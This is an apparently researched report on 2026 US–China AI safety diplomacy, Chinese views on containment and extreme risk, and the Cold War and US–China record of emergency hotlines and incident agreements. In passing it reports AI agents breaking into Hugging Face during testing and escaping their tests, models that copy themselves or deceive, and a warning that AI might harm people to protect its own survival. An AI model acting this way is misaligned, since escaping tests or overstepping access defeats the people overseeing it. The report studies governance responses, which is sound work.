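The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports. The organization's stated purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI and to narrow the gap with richer ones. None of the aims in the conference statement involves inspecting laboratories or limiting models. Any country may join, but Xiao writes that some in Washington see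 the organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

A few lines of the conference statement are also closer to the agenda with Washington. China called on the world's leading AI companies to develop their models cautiously and fit them with "necessary guardrails". It also wanted international arrangements for managing crises when terrorists or criminals misuse AI. So two months before the presidents agreed on the incident channel, Beijing had already publicly supported crisis arrangements, though none specifically with the United States.

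Beijing describes the talks as part of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Xi and Trump adopted in May for US–China ties as a whole. In nuclear strategy, *strategic stability* usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Chinese officials use the term more loosely, to mean that the two powers compete without sudden shocks. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in September that AI was a good example of how to build such stability, because the need for cooperation was growing alongside the competition.

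This description links the AI talks to every other disagreement between the two countries, so a new American chip rule could harm the talks even if nobody mentioned chips in them.

### The fear of containment

In June, People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, supported the new dialogue but accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety could become another way to contain China's technological rise, The Korea Times reports. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media article, perhaps the one containing this warning, that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

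In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The report also gives his view that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, privately accepted the need for some cooperation.

Wu Xinbo, who heads international studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, openly accused the Americans of wanting to use an AI dialogue to delay China's progress. He was speaking at a security forum in Beijing about a week before the Washington summit, and said China "must be very careful", according to UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*. But he also said the two sides should sit down together and consider writing a set of rules, since they had about 90 percent of the world's AI capability between them.

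The suspicion has some basis. McGuire's plan is to widen the American lead until Beijing accepts limits. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, he also wanted stricter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing, which he expected to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, accepts in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* that such controls may have legitimate security reasons. But he says they could easily turn into competition policy if Washington judged them by whether they delayed Chinese AI.

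But neither McGuire nor Amodei speaks for the Trump administration, and the September agreement doesn't require China to hold anything back. An exchange about testing would be a poor way to contain a rival. Wu himself had seen no sign that Washington intended to slow its own development. The suspicion would do more damage if someone proposed limits. Trump has said the Chinese want to stop American progress, so either government might reject a fair limit as a trick.

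A related worry is who will write the rules. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Bessent said in May that the United States would build its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI models and then take them to the world. By the time Yuyuan Tantian discussed the subject after the Washington summit, in CCTV News' *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), it had become more hopeful about cooperation. But it complained that Western AI safety experts often discuss China while few Chinese people belong to their circle. It argued that rules made under American leadership, without China, would not gain wide acceptance.

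Sun thinks both countries want AI to be safe, and that their real disagreement is over how to balance safety with development and who defines the safety rules. Washington could address the complaint about who defines the rules more easily than the fear of containment, because Chinese experts could help write definitions and tests without receiving any American technology.

### What Chinese scholars would put on the agenda

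Xiao has made one of the most detailed Chinese proposals. She borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries.

| Kind of risk | What the two governments could do | How Xiao rates the prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Name infrastructure that deserves special protection; draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities; make watermarks on AI content compatible; act together against fraud and deepfakes | The clearest chance of early cooperation |
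| Malfunctions of advanced AI | Compare tests, risk categories and release practices; report incidents; set up a technical working group that meets regularly | Room for agreement even while the countries compete |
| Effects on society as a whole | Protect children; prepare workers and schools | Perhaps the least sensitive politically, and the easiest place to show goodwill |

Most of this is risk management, but a list of cyber activities that both governments considered unacceptable would be an agreement to limit conduct, even if the list were voluntary. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep even shared norms out of the talks, so a moderate Chinese agenda goes beyond the narrowest American one.

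Xiao also says progress would be easier if the governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and if researchers could meet without fearing that it would make later travel harder. Washington did not follow the first suggestion in November. It issued new rules on remote access to chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen summit, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still met Trump, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether the rules affected the officials' session planned for later that month.

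The three Fudan researchers who analysed the May summit give chips even more weight, calling them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. On that view, Washington could share a great deal about safety and still look insincere because of its chip policy.

In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li proposes that the two countries start by notifying each other of major AI incidents and rehearsing extreme scenarios. Li adds that they could learn from each other, since China has experience in regulating algorithms and synthetic media, and the United States in deploying frontier models safely and sharing information between government and companies. Li works at a state research institute, so these ideas may be closer to official thinking than those of university scholars.

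Li goes further, saying that military uses of AI must have limits and that an international framework could draw red lines for the competition. Together with Wu's call for a set of rules, this suggests that participants in the Chinese debate do not oppose limits in principle. Neither scholar addresses the harder question of which limits China should accept.

Yuyuan Tantian is more specific about incidents. In its CCTV News article, it said the two countries should first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen when one side fails to report. This duty to report would bind China too, and it goes well beyond anything the two governments have published. The account does not officially speak for the government, but someone close to the Chinese negotiators told it that time had been short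 in September, so each side had mainly explained its attitude and concerns. The two sides planned to move on to specific problems in November.

### What experts in the two countries say about extreme risk

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find more search terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". In both countries, they favoured statements by officials, senior academics and people at leading AI companies.

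People in both countries have voiced similar fears. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet censorship, warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to protect their own survival. In the United States, Amodei told senators that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes, and Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention.

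Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so their collection doesn't show how common these views were. They describe the Chinese scholars who worried about human survival as an influential minority. The individuals quoted on the Chinese side were scientists, while the American examples also included several members of Congress. Chinese official texts focused more on fair access to AI and on content that "violates core Socialist values". But the national committee on cybersecurity standards told companies that year to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves.

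Sullivan thinks a difference remains. He says the Chinese are less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI will transform everything, and that they saw American talk about losing control of AI as rather abstract. Yuyuan Tantian draws a similar contrast, writing that Americans worry about the destruction of human society, while the Chinese worry about the harm AI does in use.

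This contrast is probably overstated. The list of risks that Yuyuan Tantian cites as an example of American thinking, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, includes everyday harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The newest Chinese safety framework covers models that improve themselves or escape from tests. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI and thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power. Xiao adds that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese AI company, have both recently discussed AGI in public. The two countries now seem to differ mostly in emphasis, and their officials may differ more than the people who build the models.

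Language makes the gap harder to measure. Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security, as the Chinese researcher Zhu Yan told Yuyuan Tantian. When a Chinese official calls for AI *anquan*, an American can't tell from the word alone whether the official is thinking of a model that escapes its developers or of an attack by a foreign power.

Chinese state television has also begun to tell a general audience about extreme risk. In October, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) compared the threat from AI to that from nuclear weapons and showed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying that no country wants AI to take over. It illustrated the danger with American failures, including a military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, so viewers could easily conclude that they should fear American AI in particular.

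### Which dangers Beijing takes seriously

Beijing may first have agreed to discuss AI safety because it had little to lose. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials initially received the idea coldly. He says they changed their minds when they realized that the world expected the two powers to show leadership and that the subject had no great drawback for them. Sullivan remembers real conviction among China's top leaders, but much less urgency than on the American side.

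The release of Mythos to selected users seems to have made the talks more urgent for Beijing. Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society, writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first dismissed the model's abilities as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They later began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Sullivan also believes Beijing's urgency has grown.

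This fear is very likely sincere, because it concerns China's own networks. It gives Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse, warnings about cyberattacks and a way to communicate in a crisis, but not to slow its own AI development. It could even lead Beijing to hurry, since a country that fears a rival's tools usually wants its own.

Chinese law is also strictest about the dangers that matter most to the government. A company that offers generative AI to the public may have to pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms, as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express. These rules place real burdens on Chinese companies, so they can't be only for show. But they apply only to services offered to the public, and no independent evaluator has a right to follow a model throughout its training. A model used only in a company's own laboratory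 might therefore escape close inspection. This gap is serious for anyone worried about loss of control, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, did so during testing.

Restricting open models would be a precaution that requires a bigger sacrifice from China. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. The evidence so far is mixed. That same month, China praised open source in the Shanghai statement, and Xiao notes that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to American systems. MacCarthy also says that Chinese leaders fear the United States could use advanced models to attack Chinese networks. If that were the motive for restricting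 models, the restrictions would be little evidence that Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI.

Lee expects Beijing to introduce guardrails while speeding up the use of AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead. A government with those priorities could be a good partner in talks on cyberattacks and terrorism. Persuading it to hold back its best models would be much harder, because it would have to give up an advantage it wants in order to prevent a danger it considers less urgent.

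## Do emergency channels between rivals get used when they are needed?

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is based on the old idea that a line set up in calm times will help in a crisis. A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, had already applied this idea to AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing first among the participants' proposals.

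Washington has more than sixty years' experience with emergency channels, first with Moscow and then with Beijing. The channels differed greatly in what they required of the people who used them.

| Channel | What each side had to report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Nothing in particular, but each side had to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly | The other head of government |
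| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents and alarming signals on missile-warning systems, if they could lead to war; some planned missile launches | The other government, by hotline if urgent |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead; collisions and other incidents | Mariners, by radio, for the warnings; naval attachés in the two capitals for the incidents |
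| US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Missile launches and other notices already required by agreements | A permanently staffed office in the other capital |
| US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Nothing at the time of an incident; each side could raise its concerns at meetings | Delegations from the two defence ministries |
| US–China Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Nothing in particular | Senior defence officials, by arranged call |

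### Why the hotline carried text

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had proposed a direct link four years earlier, and both leaders had shown interest but had not reached an agreement. After the crisis, their governments took only eight months to agree on one, signing on 20 June 1963. In a statement that day, Kennedy (1963) called the link "a limited but practical step forward".

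The Moscow-Washington hotline connected teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, not red telephones as many people imagine, and each side wrote in its own language. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that the planners rejected a telephone because it could have made war more likely. A leader might lose his temper or phrase something badly, or an interpreter might make a mistake, and the other leader might react at once. Text gave both sides time to think and to translate properly.

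The Americans wanted to keep the hotline for emergencies, meaning military crises that directly threatened either country and moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. But they saw no need to specify these situations in advance, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The agreement did not require either side to send a message, so each leader could decide what counted as an emergency.

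### Six days in June 1967

The hotline's first serious test was the war of June 1967 between Israel and Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States was Israel's most powerful supporter. Neither government used the hotline as the crisis built up from 12 May to 4 June. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters through their diplomats at the end of May.

The Six-Day War broke out on 5 June 1967, and Kosygin sent Johnson a message at 7:47 that morning, Washington time. Johnson replied at 8:57, a little over an hour later, according to a note with the declassified text, *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. They sent 19 messages in six days.

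Moscow's first message arrived quickly, but it contained nothing that couldn't have waited a few hours for an ambassador to deliver. Simon and Simon argue that Moscow probably drafted it before the war and sent it to gain time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the equipment beforehand, and his message mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had joined in hours earlier. This evidence is circumstantial, and Moscow may have been badly informed.

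The next day, the governments took longer to prepare their messages than the line took to carry them. About ten hours passed between the Soviet leadership's decision on a message and its transmission, and Johnson took another five to answer. By then, the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had already reached the same deadlock as their leaders. The ambassadors then agreed on a ceasefire resolution, after Moscow had ignored some of its own security rules to get new instructions to its ambassador. Kosygin used the hotline to tell Johnson about the agreement, but Johnson already knew about it.

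The most successful exchange came on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean, and American aircraft were about to fly towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for a force entering the war. Johnson sent an explanation to Kosygin, who had not yet heard of the attack. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

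Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take all necessary measures, "including military". Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, recounts that Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The leaders exchanged six messages over about three hours. In theirs, the Americans made no threats and reported that Israel was about to stop. At Johnson's request, Kosygin contacted the Syrian government, which the Americans could no longer reach through an embassy.

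The fighting ended on 10 June, partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted. Johnson later told Kosygin that the hotline had eased the situation. The documents support this claim for the attack on the USS Liberty and for the last hours of 10 June, but Kosygin's threat had also made that day more dangerous. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was useful for passing information but poor for negotiating.

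Of these exchanges, the Liberty one is closest to an AI accident that looks like an attack, because the United States knew what its own forces were doing and could explain before the Soviet Union had to guess.

### Crises that went around the line

The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* lists further uses of the Washington–Moscow hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Neither the US nor the Soviet government published a full record. Miller notes that Henry Kissinger, according to his memoir, helped draft a message that the Nixon administration sent to Moscow in 1971 "to keep up the pressure".

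In October 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops to the Middle East alone, in a letter sent through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States raised its military readiness on 24–25 October and replied through the embassy. By most accounts, Nixon was asleep and his advisers wrote the reply in his name. The episode is often described as a success for the hotline. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, for example, lists it among the hotline's achievements and says that Nixon and Brezhnev calmed the situation after the American alert. But a trusted ambassador and a few officials with authority to answer did much of what people credit to the hotline.

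In August 1968, Moscow also sent Ambassador Dobrynin to the White House to tell Johnson that Soviet-led troops were entering Czechoslovakia. In cases like these, leaders had another quick way to reach each other, so the hotline didn't fail just because they left it unused.

Neither side is known to have used the hotline in November 1983, when NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and some Soviet officials feared that it concealed a real attack. Historians disagree about how close the danger was. An emergency line can't correct a misunderstanding if neither side sees a reason to use it. The Americans did not realize how worried Moscow was, and a Soviet official who suspected a surprise attack had little reason to ask the suspected attacker about it.

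President Jimmy Carter, by contrast, used the line when there was no emergency. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) examines the ten or perhaps twelve messages he and Brezhnev exchanged from 1977 to 1980. Carter started all six exchanges, and none concerned a crisis likely to lead to war between the superpowers.

In the first hotline message, Carter wanted to improve the tone of the arms control talks. The message alarmed the Soviet side, which replied through ordinary diplomats and asked him privately not to use the hotline that way again. After the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, he used it to condemn Brezhnev, then said on television that Brezhnev's reply was false. A year later, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, justified sending a warning about Poland over the hotline partly by saying that it had already been used outside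 crises.

The researchers coded each message for emotions linked to trust or distrust and found that the correspondence became much angrier. Their method relies on judgement, and relations were getting worse anyway, so the letters don't prove that Carter's use of the hotline damaged it. But they do show why restraint matters, because if hotline messages might be ordinary complaints, the recipient has less reason to treat the next one as urgent.

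### False alarms that nobody reported

Unlike the hotline, the 1971 agreement specified what the governments should report. Each had to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. They had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other country's direction.

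Some evidence suggests that the agreement helped with a real accident. RTÉ reports that a Soviet hotline message in 1984 stopped the Americans from misinterpreting a missile that had gone off course. A Soviet cruise missile did stray across Norway into Finland that December, but the text of the message is not public, so it is hard to say how much the message helped.

Emergency channels have a worse record on false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a training programme simulating a Soviet attack got into the computers of the North American air defence command, and for several minutes the screens showed a massive launch. Washington did not tell Moscow. Brezhnev learned of it after the American press did, and wrote to Carter to complain about the danger. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely showed American missiles on their way, and Moscow kept the incident secret for years.

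The agreement could be read to allow both silences. A computer error is arguably neither an unidentified object nor interference, and an official who had already dismissed an alarm could say that it no longer created a risk of war. Each government decided for itself whether it had to report, and reporting would have revealed a weakness in its defences. A duty to report an embarrassing failure is therefore weakest when the failure ends well, even though the other side could learn a great deal from the report.

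The duty to announce launches was simpler. A launch is easy to define, its date is known in advance and satellites will probably detect it anyway, so a government gains little by hiding it. In 1988, Washington and Moscow extended the duty to all launches of their long-range ballistic missiles and required at least a day's notice.

### How two navies learned to avoid collisions

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly followed, harassed and sometimes struck one another. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two sessions of nine days each, because the subject was practical and drew little political attention. The two sides signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

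Unlike the hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for behaviour. Ships had to keep a safe distance while watching each other and stay out of the other navy's formations. They could not simulate attacks, throw objects at the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Neither country had to give up a ship or a patrol. When something went wrong, the naval attachés exchanged information, and both navies reviewed the year's incidents at an annual meeting.

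Incidents in the Barents Sea tested these arrangements in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An American ship, the USS Harlan County, was observing Soviet exercises there. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) writes that the Americans counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, followed by two more incidents. They protested to the Soviet naval attaché, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May.

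M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against delaying the review because Moscow might claim that the Americans had broken the agreement, and because the review was the proper place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule but refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

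US Navy secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". After the Soviets complained, the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, as FAS reports. He had reason to praise his service's agreement, and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. But his praise is more credible because he belonged to an administration that was very suspicious of Moscow. A practice that stops soon after a complaint is also better evidence that the agreement worked than a general decline in incidents.

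The agreement covered only the high seas and could not settle disputes about where ships had a right to be. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement also did not end dangerous flying. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft flew low and close over an American destroyer, the USS Donald Cook, in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

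The two navies were still holding their annual review in May 2021, when they met in Moscow seven years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, so other navies evidently found the model worth copying.

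### Routine messages

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988 to handle routine work. Their staff exchanged notices that arms control and other agreements required, while the hotline remained for the leaders. The work grew as later treaties added information about inspections and the movement of weapons. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

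Even then, Moscow said it would keep announcing launches of its long-range missiles. In November 2024, it used the centres to warn Washington about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, and the two countries were on opposite sides of a major war. Russia may also have wanted to draw attention to its new weapon, but the warning made the Americans less likely to mistake the launch for something worse. It worked partly because staff at both ends had handled thousands of ordinary messages.

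There is less evidence of use for emergency lines that carry no routine traffic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) records that the United States and Russia agreed on a dedicated de-escalation line early in the war in Ukraine. American officials had used it once by November 2022. Rare use is hard to interpret, because even a good emergency line may go unused if there are few emergencies.

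A notice also has to reach the right people inside the government that receives it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket and feared it might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

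### Calls to Beijing

China and the United States agreed in April 1998 to set up a hotline between their leaders. A year later, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton called the bombing a mistake and tried to reach the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, who did not take his call for about a week. Hotlines are meant for messages like Clinton's, which assure the other side that an attack was an accident. But many Chinese people did not believe the bombing was an accident, and Jiang would have had political reasons not to be seen accepting Clinton's assurance quickly.

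The two defence ministries had signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Like the Incidents at Sea agreement, it provided for regular meetings of military officers on safety at sea and in the air, but it set no rules for encounters and did not require either side to report an incident as it happened. In December 2000 the Americans had complained about dangerous Chinese interceptions, without result.

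On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without clearance, and China held its 24 crew for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, could not get an answer from them in the first hours. He negotiated the crew's release with the Foreign Ministry, and the talks ended with a carefully worded American letter expressing regret for Wang's death and for the landing.

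The maritime agreement played little part until September, when officers from both sides discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam. It gave them a useful way to review incidents afterward, but not to manage them as they happened. It also couldn't resolve the underlying dispute, because China objected to the American flights themselves, which the United States considered lawful.

Washington and Beijing added the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. In 2015 they added a procedure for using it to notify each other of a military crisis. One side must request a call in advance, and the other decides whether to take it. This gives Chinese officers time to get instructions but also makes it easy to refuse. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained that hotlines to China had rung endlessly in empty rooms.

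But arranged calls have sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that none was coming. He spoke to Li again in January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Milley later told the Senate that he had made the first call to reduce tension. No attack or clash followed, though none may have been likely. Milley had spoken to Li before and, unlike the Americans in 1983, knew that the other side was worried, so he knew what to explain.

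On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, while Beijing called it a weather balloon that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry declined, saying the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The crisis passed without a military clash, and American and Chinese diplomats met two weeks later. The refusal did no obvious lasting harm this time, but it came just after the shootdown, when each military was preparing for the other's next move.

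China's neighbours have had similar trouble with hotlines. The Arms Control Association notes that China and South Korea rarely used the lines that their navies and air forces opened in 2008, and never tested them in a simulated crisis. North Korea did not answer South Korea's calls for almost two years from February 2016. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for their use in crises. That would help explain why a government might stop answering when relations worsen.

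### Whether safety measures reward the side that takes the risks

Chinese officials are reluctant to talk partly because making collisions less dangerous would let Washington send more patrols at less risk. Most dangerous encounters happen near China, because American ships and aircraft operate off its coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate off the American coast. Critics compare such talks to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In March 2023, foreign minister Qin Gang said guardrails could not prevent a crash if the United States kept speeding down the wrong road. Three months later, defence minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft not to come so close.

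The argument is sound if American behaviour depends on the danger. Suppose each patrol costs China an amount *h* even if nothing goes wrong, because it gathers intelligence or challenges a Chinese claim. It also has a chance *q* of causing an accident, which would cost China *K*. With *n* patrols, China's expected cost is

*n*(*h* + *qK*).

A good channel reduces *K*, the harm from an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 4 and *qK* is 2, so that each patrol does China 6 units of harm. If the channel halves *K*, the harm per patrol falls to 5. But if Washington responds by flying more than 20 percent more patrols, the total harm to China is greater than it was without the channel.

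American officials reply that *n* does not depend on *K*. They say the patrols are lawful and will continue whatever Beijing does. They also say the danger comes from the way Chinese pilots intercept the patrols. Austin said in Singapore in June 2023 that dialogue was a necessity and not a reward.

History mostly supports the American view that danger does not discourage patrols. After the EP-3 collision, China held the American crew for 11 days and the aircraft for three months, yet the United States resumed surveillance flights off China within about five weeks. An accident that serious barely interrupted the flights, so a telephone line would hardly have encouraged many more. But this also means a channel offers Beijing nothing on *h*, the part of the problem it cares about most.

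The Soviet navy, by contrast, was sailing far from home and following American carriers by the 1970s, so each navy could cause collisions or suffer them. Rules that protected ships under surveillance helped both sides. China may become more interested in such rules as its own forces travel farther.

The seat belt argument also doesn't explain why China refused to talk during the balloon incident. China's own craft had entered another country's airspace, so by that reasoning China was the driver who needed the seat belt. Its refusal looks more like a protest, or an unwillingness to listen to a reprimand.

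Beijing could raise the same objection about AI, since the best-known escapes of AI agents so far have involved American companies. It might argue that an incident channel makes it safer for Washington to let those companies take risks. That would be persuasive only if fear of a diplomatic crisis were restraining the companies, and competition and domestic regulation seem to influence them far more. A channel would therefore probably have little effect on how careful they are, but Beijing might still resent one that was used mostly for American explanations of incidents.

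### What the working channels had in common

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from earlier talks that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in it. They use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model. Their account of what makes a dialogue last is reasonable, but the EP-3 collision showed that a lasting dialogue can still be of little help on the day of an accident, when an emergency channel needs somebody who can answer.

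The person who answers an emergency call needs the authority to respond. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leadership's instructions to its diplomats at the United Nations in New York fell behind events, even though the leaders were meeting throughout the war and could approve messages together. China's defence minister does not command the armed forces in operations, because they answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. He takes a risk if he answers an unexpected American call before his superiors have decided what to say. A prepared first reply, such as confirming receipt and promising to investigate, would need less authority than an explanation or apology.

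The channel for incidents at sea worked better because American and Soviet officers used it themselves. They faced the same physical danger and could discuss a manoeuvre without settling who was right about Afghanistan. An admiral who agreed that fighters should approach bombers differently could also order the change. With AI, officials on either side may first have to find out from a private company what happened.

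When a channel covered a narrow subject, it was easier to tell whether a message was required, as the contrast between missile launches and false alarms shows. Regular meetings gave both navies a reason not to treat each incident as a new political decision, because each side expected to meet again within a year and to need the other's cooperation on its own complaints.

These conditions were met most clearly in cases where both sides already wanted to avoid collisions, so the design of the channel was not the only reason for success. The Pentagon reported far fewer risky Chinese interceptions after Biden and Xi restored military talks at Woodside in November 2023, but Xi may have ordered both the talks and the reduction in interceptions to improve relations. Good procedures probably can't make a government answer the phone when its leader wants to show anger, but they can help when the leader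 has no objection and officials would otherwise not know whom to call, what to report or whether they were allowed to speak.

Washington and Moscow also tested their hotline every day. The first test message, in August 1963, was the "quick brown fox" sentence followed by the numerals, so that operators could check every key.

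## What an AI incident channel would have to do

The Moscow hotline carried messages from leaders who already knew what they wanted to say. After an AI accident, the government that should send a warning may not know about it, because the system belongs to a private company. The company has to notice the problem and tell its own government. Officials then have to decide whether the problem is serious enough to report abroad, and an office has to send a message that the other side can trust and answer. Afterwards, both governments need to find out what went wrong.

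The two governments have settled very little about what an AI incident channel would have to do. Their texts, both printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to establishing a channel. On 20 September, Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

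The White House also set a limit when Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The rest of the channel's design exists only as proposals, mostly from researchers.

### Agents that escaped their tests in 2026

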